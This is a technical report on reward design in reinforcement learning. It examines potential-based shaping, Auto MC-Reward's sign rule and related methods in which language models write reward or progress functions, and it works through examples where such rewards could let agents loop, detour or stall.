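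$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. An episode of N steps leaves γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started and where and when it finished. The starting term is the same whatever the agent does. If the last potential is zero, shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return and can't change their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any added reward of another form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless one assumes something about how the environment works.

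Because of the same cancellation, the agent gains nothing by going in circles. If it picks up the key and drops it again, it gets 0.297 and then −0.3. The second reward comes a step later, so discounting reduces it to −0.297 and the total is zero. In general, a loop of n steps that returns to state s adds (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero without discounting and slightly negative if γ is below 1 and the potential is positive.

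The last state of an episode must have a potential of zero, which is easy to miss because it seems natural to give the goal the highest potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample in which an agent chooses between two goals, one worth 0 with potential 1,000 and one worth 100 with potential 10. With γ = 0.99 and a starting state of potential 0, the agent gets 990 for the worthless goal and 109.9 for the good one. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the values 0 and 100. Grześ shows that the rule applies to any state where an episode stops, including one where it runs out of steps.

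This rule also explains why adding a constant to every reward can change how policies rank. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding k to every step is the same as using a constant potential of k/(γ − 1), or −100k at γ = 0.99. The ranking changes only because this potential doesn't go to zero at the end of the episode. If it did, the last step would add 100k instead of k, which would make up for the later bonuses the agent loses by finishing. A bonus of 0.05 per step would therefore leave the ranking unchanged if every ending, including the lava, gave a bonus of 5. Müller and Kudenko warn that rewards this large can disrupt training, because the agent may concentrate on reaching any ending it knows.

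The guarantee does not cover how fast the agent learns. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if only the goal gives a reward and final potentials are zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, just as they do without shaping. Shaping can still help, because Q-learning and PPO also learn from individual steps, and the agent receives the 0.297 for the key long before later shaping rewards cancel it. In effect, shaping gives the agent better starting estimates. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose starting estimates already include the potential.

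Even a perfect potential can fail to help if the other starting estimates are wrong. Müller and Kudenko used the true value of every state as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid. Agents with starting estimates of 1 or −1 hadn't converged after 100,000 steps, while those with starting estimates of 0.01 learned quickly.

Slow progress can also earn a negative reward. If the potential rises from 0.8 to 0.805 at γ = 0.99, the added reward is −0.003. Standing still would give −0.008, so progress is the better choice, but an agent may rate an untried action above it.

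### Bonuses for milestones

Most reward code written by language models gives bonuses instead, such as 0.2 the first time the agent picks up the key. A one-time bonus resembles a potential that rises by 0.2 at the milestone and stays there. The potential version would add 0.198 at the pickup, then subtract 0.002 at each later step and 0.2 at the end of the episode. The bonus omits these subtractions, so the agent keeps the full 0.2. It does at least avoid what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, in which repeated bonuses outweigh the task's own reward.

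The difference hardly matters in DoorKey, where every successful route includes picking up the key, but it matters when the agent can reach the goal without the milestone. Suppose finding a diamond is worth 1 and the code adds 0.2 for the first piece of coal, which an agent that starts with an iron pickaxe doesn't need. Going straight to the diamond takes 40 steps and returns 0.68. Fetching coal on step 10 and reaching the diamond on step 60 returns 0.74, about 0.55 for the diamond and 0.18 for the coal, so the agent learns to make the detour. If a potential replaced the bonus, the detour would return only 0.55. Wang and colleagues say that one-time bonuses can change which course of action the agent prefers, so they claim no guarantee for the reward functions in their study.

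Keeping the bonus also gives an episode in which the agent fetches the key but runs out of time a higher return than one in which it does nothing, so the guidance lasts until the agent finds the goal. For a hard task with an unavoidable milestone, I expect the bonus to be the more practical choice.

### Potentials supplied by a model

The guarantee holds no matter how bad the potential is, which makes this form attractive for rewards from an unreliable model. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a language model produce a plan and assigns potentials to the states or actions in it, in environments including versions of Mario and Minecraft. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* (2024) also builds potentials from a language model's knowledge, and warns that this kind of shaping can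 slow learning as well as speed it up.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested the idea on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a microwave. They gave pairs of images from the agent's attempts to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, and asked it which image was closer to the goal. A small neural network learned from these answers to score images. The researchers mapped its scores to the range from 0 to 0.9, used them as the potential and set the potential to zero at the end of each episode. The goal was worth 1 per step, so reaching it always left the agent with a positive reward.

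Agents learned faster with this shaping than with the sparse reward alone on the five tasks where the model's answers were better than chance, but the gain was slight on the other two. For comparison, the researchers added the learned scores of an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, directly to the sparse reward. This worked about as well on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others, including the button task. On the button task, the model's answers were right only 59% of the time, yet potential-based shaping still beat a dense reward designed by people. Each method had five training runs, so the ranking on any single task is uncertain.

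Another test replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Even when every answer was wrong, agents eventually learned to open a door, though more slowly at first than with the sparse reward. Learning sped up when at least 60% of the answers were right. This is good evidence that potential-based shaping tolerates errors that would make an ordinary reward unusable, although the tests used robot arms and image comparisons, not reward code.

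Reward code could have the same protection if the language model wrote only Φ, and a fixed line of code computed the difference in potential and set the final potential to zero. The model could then misjudge the size of every potential without changing which policy is best, though its mistakes could still waste a lot of training time.

### Taking the sign of a reward

Replacing each reward by its sign, or clipping it to the range from −1 to 1 as many Atari agents do, is a nonlinear change that can reverse which of two policies is better. Suppose one policy collects a reward of 5 and three rewards of −1 on separate steps, while another does nothing and collects no reward. Ignoring discounting, the first has a return of 2 and the second has a return of 0. Either change turns the 5 into 1, so the first policy's return becomes 1 − 3 = −2 and doing nothing becomes the better policy.

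The result depends on whether the code takes the sign before or after adding the rewards. If all four rewards fell on the same step and the code added them first, the total of 2 would have a positive sign. Auto MC-Reward adds up the dense terms within a step before taking the sign, so a large term can outweigh several small ones on that step but not rewards on other steps. Taking signs is safe if all the nonzero rewards have the same size, because it then only rescales them.

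Replacing rewards with their signs also removes the guarantee of potential-based shaping. In the DoorKey example, the added reward for carrying the key is −0.003 per step. Taking signs turns this into −1, which cancels the +1 for picking up the key after a single step. If the agent picks up the key on step 8, opens the door on step 14 and reaches the goal on step 20, the signs of the added rewards sum to −9, while standing still at the start gives 0.

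The sizes of intermediate rewards also affect how quickly an agent learns. In the 60-state corridor, Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state, with a reward of 1 at the goal and −1 at ordinary states. Agents learned more slowly when every subgoal gave −0.7 than when there were no subgoals. They learned much faster when the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal. If each reward is replaced by its sign, −0.7 and −1 both become −1, so subgoals worth −0.7 give the same reward as ordinary states.

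## Letting the model choose only the sign of a reward

Auto MC-Reward takes the sign of everything GPT-4 writes. Li and colleagues call this a scale constraint, a rule that fixes or limits the size of the rewards a language model may assign. The reward for each step combines the signs of the two functions that GPT-4 writes, `sparse` for success and heavy punishments and `dense` for guidance along the way:

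$$R = \operatorname{sgn}(\text{sparse}) \times 1 + \operatorname{sgn}(\text{dense}) \times 0.1$$

where sgn turns any positive number into 1, any negative number into −1, and leaves 0 as it is. This allows nine values.

| | `dense` positive | `dense` zero | `dense` negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sparse` positive | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| `sparse` zero | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| `sparse` negative | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

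Li and colleagues want to keep the reward within a reasonable range so that GPT-4 can focus on which situations the code should cover. They call adjusting the values trivial by comparison.

GPT-4 still has some control over the size of a reward, because it decides which function handles each event. For example, getting hurt can subtract 0.1 if the code handles it in `dense`, or 1 if in `sparse`.

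The prompt gives the exact line of code that applies the formula, but GPT-4 has to copy it and can make mistakes. Li and colleagues print one long exchange with GPT-4 in which all three versions of the diamond function have the weights swapped, with 1 for the sign of `dense` and 0.1 for the sign of `sparse`. In the third version, a step with lava in view subtracts 1 and dying subtracts 0.1. GPT-4 also reviewed each version, but the only problem it found was an unrelated bug in the first. The finished function has the correct weights. It would be safer for the training program to apply the formula.

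### Numbers inside `dense` act as votes

The prompt tells GPT-4 that the magnitude of the return value does not matter. This is true of the total each function returns, because the code uses only its sign. But the magnitudes of the numbers added to get that total do matter, because they can change the sign.

In the diamond function, getting nearer to a visible diamond adds 1, lava in view subtracts 1, and a badly tilted camera subtracts 2. The table shows the reward from `dense` after the vote, assuming the agent has not lost health.

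| Situation | Nearer to the diamond | Same distance | Farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lava, camera in range | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Lava in view, camera in range | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| No lava, camera out of range | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If the camera penalty were −1, its row would match the row for lava, and approaching would still be better than staying put. At −2, the penalty outweighs the reward for approaching, so an agent looking at the ceiling gets the same reward whichever way it walks. A penalty of −20 would have the same effect as −2, because the positive terms in `dense` never total more than +1. In `sparse`, +100 for reaching the diamond gives the same reward as +1.

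The reward for attacking a cow also depends on the sign of a sum. The function adds 5 when the agent does damage, adds 1 when the cow gets nearer, and subtracts 1 when it gets farther away. A hit on a retreating cow therefore totals 4 and gives a reward of +0.1. If GPT-4 had assigned 1 to the hit, the two terms would have cancelled and the agent would have received no reward for it.

The prompt's request for a revision includes a suggestion to balance the reward and penalty values. This makes sense for the votes inside `dense`, but it is confusing alongside the statement, in the same prompt, that magnitude is irrelevant.

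Once the total is negative, further penalties have no effect. An agent with lava in view and no diamond to approach already gets −0.1, so losing health on the same step changes nothing unless the agent dies. With the camera fix, tilting the camera until the lava disappears also gives −0.1, so the agent gains nothing over looking at the lava, while turning left or right until it disappears gives 0. Any negative number in the fix would have had the same effect.

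### How rewards of 0.1 add up

The reward for the goal is ten times the reward for a step of guidance, so the goal dominates on any single step, but not over an episode. Li and colleagues do not calculate this, so the sums below are this report's own, using the discount factor from the paper's experiments, γ = 0.99.

| Rewards | Return |
|---|---|
| +1 now, then the episode ends | 1 |
| +0.1 on each of 10 steps | 0.96 |
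| +0.1 on each of 11 steps | 1.05 |
| +0.1 on every step forever | 10 |
| +0.1 and −0.1 in turn forever | 0.05 |
| +0.1 and 0 in turn forever | 5.03 |
| −1 now, then the episode ends | −1 |
| −0.1 on every step forever | −10 |

The reward for eleven steps of guidance is larger than the reward for success. Eleven steps last about half a second in Minecraft at 20 steps per second, the rate of the recorded play that the agent first learned from.

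A reward collected at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) times the reward for one step. With γ = 0.99, the reward for the goal would have to be more than 100 times the reward for a step to outweigh that total. A ratio of ten is enough only if γ is below 0.9.

Penalties have the same problem. If an agent could do nothing to escape a reward of −0.1 per step, dying at once for a reward of −1 would be better than surviving for 11 more steps. Li and colleagues print the log of an episode in which the agent spent its last 32 steps within half a metre of lava and then died in it. The lava penalty that GPT-4 added afterwards would give those steps a return of about −2.7. In practice the agent can usually turn away from lava and get 0, so it seldom has to choose between the penalty and death.

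The positive rewards do harm if the agent can keep collecting them without finishing. Suppose it sees a diamond 64 metres away, the limit of its vision. At 0.2 metres per step, it needs 310 steps to get within 2 metres. At the start of the walk, the rewards for approaching are worth 9.6 and the reward for arriving is worth 0.04. The agent therefore responds almost entirely to the approach rewards, but this is harmless because they lead it to the diamond and stop there.

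An agent that walks back and forth in front of the diamond gains almost nothing if it takes as many steps back as forward, because the +0.1 for each step forward and the −0.1 for each step back nearly cancel. But the reward's sign doesn't depend on the length of a step, so an agent that takes five 4-centimetre steps forward and one 20-centimetre step back ends where it started with a total of +0.4, before discounting. In the logs, step lengths range from about 10 centimetres at the start of a walk to 20 at full speed.

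The tree function has a bigger gap. It gives +0.1 when a walking agent brings a tree into view but subtracts nothing when the tree goes out of view. An agent could repeatedly walk out from behind a hill and back, gaining 0.1 each time the tree reappeared. Li and colleagues don't report any agent doing this.

### The function for approaching a cow

In the printed function for finding a cow on the plains, `dense` adds 1 when a visible cow gets nearer and subtracts 1 when it gets farther away. It also adds 1 if the agent has moved at all since the last step and subtracts 1 if it hasn't, so the agent can collect this second reward for as long as it keeps moving. According to the comments, the movement term is meant to encourage exploring.

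| What happens in one step | Cow term | Movement term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent walks with no cow in view | 0 | +1 | +0.1 |
| The agent walks nearer to a cow | +1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| The agent walks away from a cow it can see | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| The agent turns on the spot with no cow in view | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| The agent stands still while a cow comes nearer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The agent walks to within 2 metres of a cow | +1 | +1 | +1.1 |

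GPT-4's numbers total 2 when the agent approaches a cow and 1 when it walks anywhere with no cow in view. Taking only the sign removes this difference, so both give a reward of +0.1.

Suppose a cow stands 12 metres away. Walking up to it takes 50 steps and has a return of 4.6, of which 0.6 is for arriving. Walking around the plains with no cow in view until the limit of 2,000 steps has a return of 10. If arriving ends the episode, the best policy for this reward function is to stay away from cows.

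In the diamond task, Li and colleagues found an agent moving back and forth in one place because an early version of the reward function counted this as active movement. GPT-4 revised the code to reward visiting new places instead. The cow function has no such condition, so moving back and forth or walking in circles would be rewarded as much as exploring.

It also treats injuries oddly. The comment describes a large penalty if the agent gets hurt, but the code checks whether health is below its maximum of 10. An agent that loses one point of health therefore gets −1 from `sparse` on every step until it recovers. One second of walking at 9 out of 10 health has a return of about −16, a larger loss than the agent could make up by wandering for a lifetime. GPT-4 put a lasting condition in the function meant for rare events, where the rule makes every penalty as large as the reward for success.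 Dying would end the losses and brings no additional penalty.

Reaching a cow would have the same effect, because the code checks for a nearby cow before it checks health. This gives an injured agent a strong reason to find a cow quickly, which a healthy agent lacks.

### Why the trained agent may approach cows anyway

The agent that Li and colleagues trained did learn to approach cows, and it succeeded in 56.3% of episodes. A scripted agent that mostly walked straight ahead succeeded in 10.8%, so steady walking doesn't explain the result. The paper presents the reward function as an example, so it may not be the exact one used to train the agent. If it was, something kept the agent from learning the policy that gets the most reward under that function.

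Part of the answer may be that the agent can't ignore a cow without losing some reward at first. If a cow is straight ahead, the agent has to make three 15-degree turns to get it out of view. Each turn gives −0.1 because the agent isn't moving, while each step towards the cow gives +0.1. An agent one step from success would have to turn away and walk 16 steps before its return exceeded the 1.1 for arriving. That is a delay of only one second, but the agent would have to learn that the detour is worth making.

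Discounting weakens the incentive to keep walking. Without it, 2,000 steps at +0.1 would be worth 200 instead of 10. PPO also gives distant outcomes less weight than the discount factor alone suggests. The version used here judges an action by adding up how much better or worse than expected the following steps turned out, multiplying by about 0.94 for each step of delay. A surprise 50 steps later therefore counts for only about 5% of its size. Anything later affects learning mainly through the agent's estimate of its future return, which has to become accurate first.

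It had little time to do so, because training lasted only 256,000 frames, about three and a half hours of play or 128 full-length cow episodes. Early on, an agent that often stands or turns has an estimated return near zero, so the 1.1 for reaching a cow is much higher than the estimate and PPO reinforces the actions that led to it. Once the agent has learned to walk all the time, its estimated return from carrying on should exceed 1.1, and reaching a cow would then be worse than the estimate. Training may have stopped before that happened. If so, training for longer with the same function could make the agent worse, which would be easy to check.

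Another influence is the penalty for departing from the policy that the agent learned by imitation. Li and colleagues add this term to the training loss:

$$L_{kl} = 0.125 \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{pt}, \pi_\theta)$$

Here π_pt is the frozen imitation policy, π_θ is the policy in training, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much their action probabilities differ. The divergence grows without limit as the new policy almost stops taking an action that the old one often took. The penalty can't explain why the agent approaches cows, because the recorded play contained no such task. It also isn't enough on its own to keep an agent on task. In the diamond task, agents trained with the same penalty and only a sparse reward often got stuck looking upwards and almost never succeeded.

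Another, simpler possibility is that training episodes continued after the agent succeeded. Li and colleagues count the task as successful when the agent gets within 2 metres of a cow, which would normally end the episode. If it didn't, an agent standing next to a cow would get about 0.9 per step, worth up to 90, and staying close to cows would be by far the best policy.

### What the rule saves and what it loses

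A language model that chooses the sizes of rewards can get them badly wrong, and its errors vary from one function to the next. Field and colleagues describe this problem in Eureka, which originally added a fixed success bonus to each reward the model wrote. The scale of the written rewards varied so widely that a single bonus could hamper learning, so they let the model scale the bonus itself. Auto MC-Reward instead fixes the sizes of both the dense and sparse rewards.

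Letting the model choose only the sign of a reward keeps rewards comparable across tasks. GPT-4 wrote 10 for reaching a tree and 100 for killing a cow, and without this rule the second task could have produced errors a hundred times as large in PPO's squared loss. With the rule, rewards in every task are between −1.1 and 1.1, and Li and colleagues could use the same learning rate and clipping range throughout. But they also divide rewards by the size of recent returns, so the rule is only partly responsible for keeping training stable.

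Ignoring the sizes of rewards makes most sense when they mean little, as is probably the case when the prompt has told the model that they don't matter. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) offers some evidence for this outside games, from reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. It estimated how uncertain each score was and gave answers the same reward if their scores were too close to tell apart. Across tests of mathematics and instruction following, training on these coarser rewards was never significantly worse than training on the raw scores, and it was often much better. But this method keeps as many levels as the scores can support, unlike the sign rule, which always keeps three for `dense`.

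With only three levels, the code can't express degrees of danger or progress directly. In the diamond function, a scratch and a nearly fatal burn both give −0.1. Opposing terms can also cancel to zero, as when the agent approaches a diamond with lava in view.

Choosing only the sign restricts GPT-4 less than it seems to, because GPT-4 can still express degree through conditions. For example, it could write a penalty that applies only when lava is within 3 metres, since the prompt gives it the distances. Penalties also add up over time, so ten steps in danger subtract about ten times as much as one. But the model can't make a milestone worth five steps of guidance, or give a very small reward on every step.

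*SWE-RL* (2025) found that a language model learned to repair software better with a graded reward than with an all-or-nothing one. The graded reward ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how closely the model's patch resembled the correct one. The all-or-nothing reward was 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, and its average was still about zero when training ended. The sign rule also discards detail, but less drastically, because `dense` still gives a reward for each step in the right direction.

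Atari research has a longer history of ignoring reward sizes, usually by clipping rewards to between −1 and 1. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this clipping as a radical change to the objective. If all the nonzero rewards are larger than 1, the agent learns to collect rewards as often as possible instead of maximising their sum. The sign rule changes `dense` in the same way, so the agent aims for many good steps and few bad ones, regardless of how good or bad each one is.

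Using only the sign of a reward often works on Atari. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) compared an agent trained on clipped rewards with one that kept the true rewards and rescaled its learning targets, on 57 games. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, clipping made eating a pellet, worth 25 points, count the same as eating a ghost, worth at least 100. Even so, the two agents performed about the same overall, and the unclipped agent did worse on some games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) gives the plausible reason that many Atari games are designed in a way that suits collecting many rewards regardless of size. That strategy suits the Minecraft tasks less well, because finding a diamond or a cow is a single event and the agent shouldn't put it off to collect more small rewards.

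### The missing comparison

Li and colleagues do not test the rule against rewards of unrestricted size. Their ablation table, which gives results with parts of the system removed, covers the code review and the analysis of failed episodes but not the scale constraint. No later study appears to have made the comparison either.

The closest comparison is the work of Wang and colleagues, who cite Auto MC-Reward and train with PPO and the same discount factor, but let the model choose rewards of any size and start their agents from scratch. The function that made an agent walk in circles gave 0.02 per forward step. The sign rule would have raised this to 0.1, so the agent would have needed a fifth as many steps to collect as much reward as the puzzle itself can give.

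Another of their examples, a reward function for DoorKey, has the same problem. It gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step the agent held the key with the door still closed. Under the sign rule, each of these rewards would be 0.1. Holding the key for one step would then be worth as much as picking it up, and holding it for 11 steps would be worth more than reaching the green square. The small value the model chose for the repeated reward limited the damage, but the agent still had a success rate of only 29% in a short trial run.

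Wang and colleagues deal with this by telling the model not to add per-step bonuses and to prefer milestones that the code rewards only once. This instruction would complement the sign rule, which limits how large a reward can be but not how often the agent can collect it. It would have ruled out the movement term in the cow function. It would also rule out the reward for each step towards a diamond, unless the code gave that reward only when the agent got closer than ever before.

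GPT-4's own numbers might even have been safer in the diamond task. Its drafts give 100 for reaching the diamond and 1 for each step of approach. At γ = 0.99, an endless series of +1 rewards is worth 100, so no finite series of approach rewards could exceed the reward for the diamond. The rule cuts the ratio from 100 to 10, so a long series of approach rewards can add up to more than the reward for the diamond. For the tree, GPT-4 wrote 10 and 1, so the rule leaves that ratio unchanged. GPT-4 had been told that sizes were irrelevant when it wrote these numbers, and a model asked to choose them carefully might do better or worse.

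Testing this would take little new code. One could remove the two sign operations from the last line of each printed function and train several seeds with and without them, changing nothing else. The cow function would be a good place to start, since taking the sign there removes the only difference in reward between approaching a cow and wandering.

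## Other ways to bound, weight and normalise rewards

Under the sign rule, the language model does not choose the sizes of rewards. In other systems, it makes part of that choice, or it outputs something other than a reward and fixed code sets the sizes.

### Exponential terms and temperatures

A reward equal to minus the distance to an object has no fixed range, because the distance could be 0.02 or 20 depending on the units and the size of the room. The prompt that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, gave to GPT-4 suggests passing such terms through an exponential:

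$$r = w\,e^{-d/T}$$

Here d is the error, such as a distance, w is the term's weight, and T is its temperature. The reward is w when the error is zero and falls towards zero as the error grows, so it stays between 0 and w. The model has to give each term of this kind its own named temperature, which makes the temperatures easy to find and change after a round of training. Field and colleagues repeat this advice in their prompts.

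A temperature that doesn't suit the distances makes the reward nearly flat. The table uses w = 1 and distances in metres.

| T | Reward at 1 m | Gain from moving from 1 m to 0.9 m | Gain from moving from 0.1 m to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.039 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.00008 | 0.632 |

With T = 0.1, an agent a metre away gains only 0.00008 by moving 10 centimetres closer, which random variation in the returns will easily hide. With T = 10, the agent gets 90% of the maximum at that distance, so moving closer adds little. The slope at distance d is (w/T)e^(−d/T), which for a given d is greatest when T = d, so a single temperature suits only one range of distances. Adding two terms, one with T = 1 and one with T = 0.1, would guide the agent both from across the room and over the last few centimetres.

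Raising a parameter called "temperature" also has opposite effects in different functions. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the code multiplies the error by the temperature, and a revision raises the temperature from 20 to 30. For an object half a turn from its target orientation, the error is 0.5 and the reward falls from 0.00005 to 0.0000003. A function that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Field and colleagues divides by the temperature, so raising it there would flatten the curve. A model that copies a temperature from one style of code to the other will get the steepness of the curve badly wrong.

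Exponentials make it easy to get a sign wrong, too. The first version of the printed example added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, which encouraged the hand to stay away. Replacing the distance with an exponential fixed this, but the revised function also penalises spinning the object too fast, by subtracting 0.2 × e^(−5(v − 0.5)) when the speed v is above 0.5. This penalty falls from 0.2 just above the limit to 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so the agent can avoid most of it by spinning the object faster. Subtracting 0.2 × (1 − e^(−5(v − 0.5))) instead would have kept the penalty bounded and made it grow with speed.

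DeepSeek-R1's function has a speed term that is too flat for the agent to learn from. It adds up to 0.5 per step for slow movement, and the training log shows a size of 0.49 at every checkpoint. The log also has the wrong sign, because the function adds the term to the reward but reports it as −0.49 under the name "velocity penalty". A model reading the log would interpret the term as a loss on every step. Ma and colleagues' prompt for revisions, which Field and colleagues reuse, does cover flat terms, instructing the model to consider changing the scale or temperature, rewriting the term, or dropping it if its values hardly change during training.

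The return can be large even when each step's reward is bounded. With w = 1 and T = 1, an agent that hovers 10 centimetres from the target gets 0.90 per step, which gives a discounted return of about 90 at γ = 0.99 if the episode never ends. If success ends the episode, the reward for success has to be at least that large, or the agent will earn more by hovering.

### A bonus and a penalty that the model can scale

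With Eureka's original fixed success bonus B, the reward was

$$R = R_{\text{LLM}} + B$$

A person has to choose the bonus B before seeing the reward function. A bonus of 1 is large if the model's reward terms add up to 0.01 per step, but hard to notice if they add up to 5.

In Text2Touch, Field and colleagues let the model's code multiply the bonus, and a penalty P for ending the episode early, by any number. In its simplest form, the reward becomes

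$$R = R_{\text{LLM}} + bB - pP$$

where the model chooses b and p. The environment still decides when the agent gets the bonus or the penalty, and the prompt doesn't spell out the conditions.

They tested this on five language models, with and without the full list of variables in the prompt. For each combination of model and prompt, they generated 100 reward functions, used short training runs to pick the best one, and then trained five policies on it for 8 billion steps each. The table gives the number of full rotations per episode for the best of those policies.

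| Model | Neither change | Full list only | Scaling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 5.46 |
| o3-mini | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 5.48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.18 | 0.02 | 5.42 | 5.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 5.26 | 5.08 |

Without scaling, the best of 1,000 functions didn't get the hand to turn the object even a fifth of the way round.

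The effect of scaling is too large to be chance, but the size of the bonus may not fully explain it. The scaling prompt also introduces the penalty and includes extra environment code that calculates both values. Input names in that code, such as `success_tolerance` and `fall_reset_dist`, could let a model guess much about what counts as success and failure. A cleaner test would give the model the same code and variables but forbid it to multiply them.

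A language model that sets the scale of a penalty can make it too small to have much effect. DeepSeek-R1's reward function multiplies the bonus by 35 near the target and the penalty by 0.01, and the penalty rounds to zero at every checkpoint in the log. If other model-written functions also made the penalty negligible, this would help explain why policies trained on model-written rewards ended their episodes sooner than those trained on the human-engineered reward.

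### Measuring progress and counting visits

In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024) present ProgressCounts, which has GPT-4 Turbo write a progress function instead of a reward function. The function measures progress on one or two stages of a task, such as how close the hands are to a cup's handles and how far the cup has turned. It also indicates whether each measure should go up or down.

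Fixed code estimates a range for each measure, divides the range into bins and combines the results, so that every state falls into one of about 1,000 bins. The agent gets its ordinary sparse reward plus a bonus for reaching bins it has seldom visited:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{c}}$$

Here c is the number of visits so far to the new state's bin, and λ is a weight that people set once for the whole benchmark. With λ = 0.001, the first visit to a bin gives 0.001, the hundredth gives 0.0001 and the ten-thousandth gives 0.00001. An agent that loops through the same bins therefore earns less and less. The bonus doesn't specifically favour progress, since an agent can also reach a rare bin by doing something useless. To encourage exploration near the goal, the code divides later stages into finer bins.

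On 20 tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, Sarukkai and colleagues got an average success rate of 0.59 from four progress functions per task. Eureka needed 80 reward functions per task for a slightly lower average. Their average fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when Sarukkai and colleagues used the sum of the progress measures directly as a reward. It was 0.34 when they kept counting visits to states but replaced the progress measures with SimHash, a general-purpose way of grouping similar states.

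Three tasks account for most of the difference between counting visits and using progress directly.

| Task | Progress with counts | Progress as reward | SimHash with counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring from a kettle | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Opening a bottle | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Opening a door outward | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

SimHash did as well as ProgressCounts on the bottle and door tasks, so the gain there came from exploration and not from the progress functions the language model wrote. Only the kettle task needed both exploration and a progress function. The comparison also slightly favours ProgressCounts, because Sarukkai and colleagues reused its best progress functions for the direct reward and gave the two alternatives one training run per task, while ProgressCounts had five.

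The method is not very sensitive to its hyperparameters. Sarukkai and colleagues varied the weight λ a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, on three tasks, a change that would affect most hand-written dense rewards more. The only large effect was on a catching task, where success fell to 0.40 at the smallest value. Halving or doubling the number of bins made little difference.

The model's own numbers were less reliable. When GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the code for the bins, two of three tasks went about as well as before, but success at swinging a cup dropped from 0.97 to zero because the model had guessed the wrong ranges for several measures. That model dates from April 2024, and a current one might guess better. But it would still be guessing, whereas a program can measure the values that actually occur.

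A progress function can also measure the wrong thing. Sarukkai and colleagues normally give the model a few helper functions for calculating distances and rotations. Without them, the model averaged the object's speed into its measure of progress on the catching task, and success fell from 0.76 to zero. Counting visits doesn't correct this, because the agent then explores different speeds as much as ways to catch.

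They also tested progress measures in eight MiniGrid mazes with locked doors and hidden keys, in place of a neural network that learns how unfamiliar each state is. With these measures, agents reached the target reward sooner in every maze, after 29 million steps instead of 72 million in the hardest one. But people had given the model a helper function that finds the shortest path around walls, so some of the knowledge about progress came from them.

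### Using progress as a potential

Potential-based shaping offers another fixed rule for turning progress into reward. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o split a task into subtasks and write a progress function Φ, which returns the number of finished subtasks plus the fraction completed of the current one. The reward is

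$$R = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \begin{cases} r_{\text{bonus}} & \text{if } s' \text{ is a success} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on tasks from two benchmarks, with five seeds each. On two hard tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, their method succeeded close to 100% of the time, while the other methods they tested stayed below 15%. Their agents also receive an encoded description of the current subtask, such as "grasp object". Without it, the agents learned more slowly but still did better than agents trained with Text2Reward's functions. Some of this lead may come from the newer language model, since Zhang and colleagues reused seven of Text2Reward's published reward functions, which an early version of GPT-4 had written.

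When they used progress directly as the reward, the success rate rose at first and then fell, while the total reward per episode kept rising. The progress function they print for moving an object to a goal shows how this can happen. The table gives its output at several points, assuming the goal is 30 centimetres from the object.

| Situation | Progress |
|---|---|
| The hand approaches from far away | 0 |
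| The hand is near the object and 10 cm above it | 1.2 |
| The hand has lifted the object by 1 cm | −27 |
| The object is 25 cm from its start and 8 cm from the goal | 2.7 |
| The object is at the goal | 1 |

Several lines of the code are wrong. The approach always scores 0 because the code compares the hand's distance to the object with itself instead of with the distance at the start of the episode. Before the object moves, progress depends on the height of the hand, so an empty hand can score more by rising. The value of −27 occurs because the code divides by how far the object has moved instead of how far it had to go. Finishing scores 1 because the last branch doesn't count the earlier subtasks.

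This function would make an agent hold the object just short of the goal and never deliver it if it were used directly as a reward, because holding it there gives 2.7 per step. When the function is used as a potential, delivery remains the best policy because the mistakes cancel over an episode. But the agent would still get a reward of about −28 the first time it lifted the object, and would have to carry the object about 11 centimetres towards the goal to offset that. Zhang and colleagues print the function as an example, and the functions used for their results may have been better.

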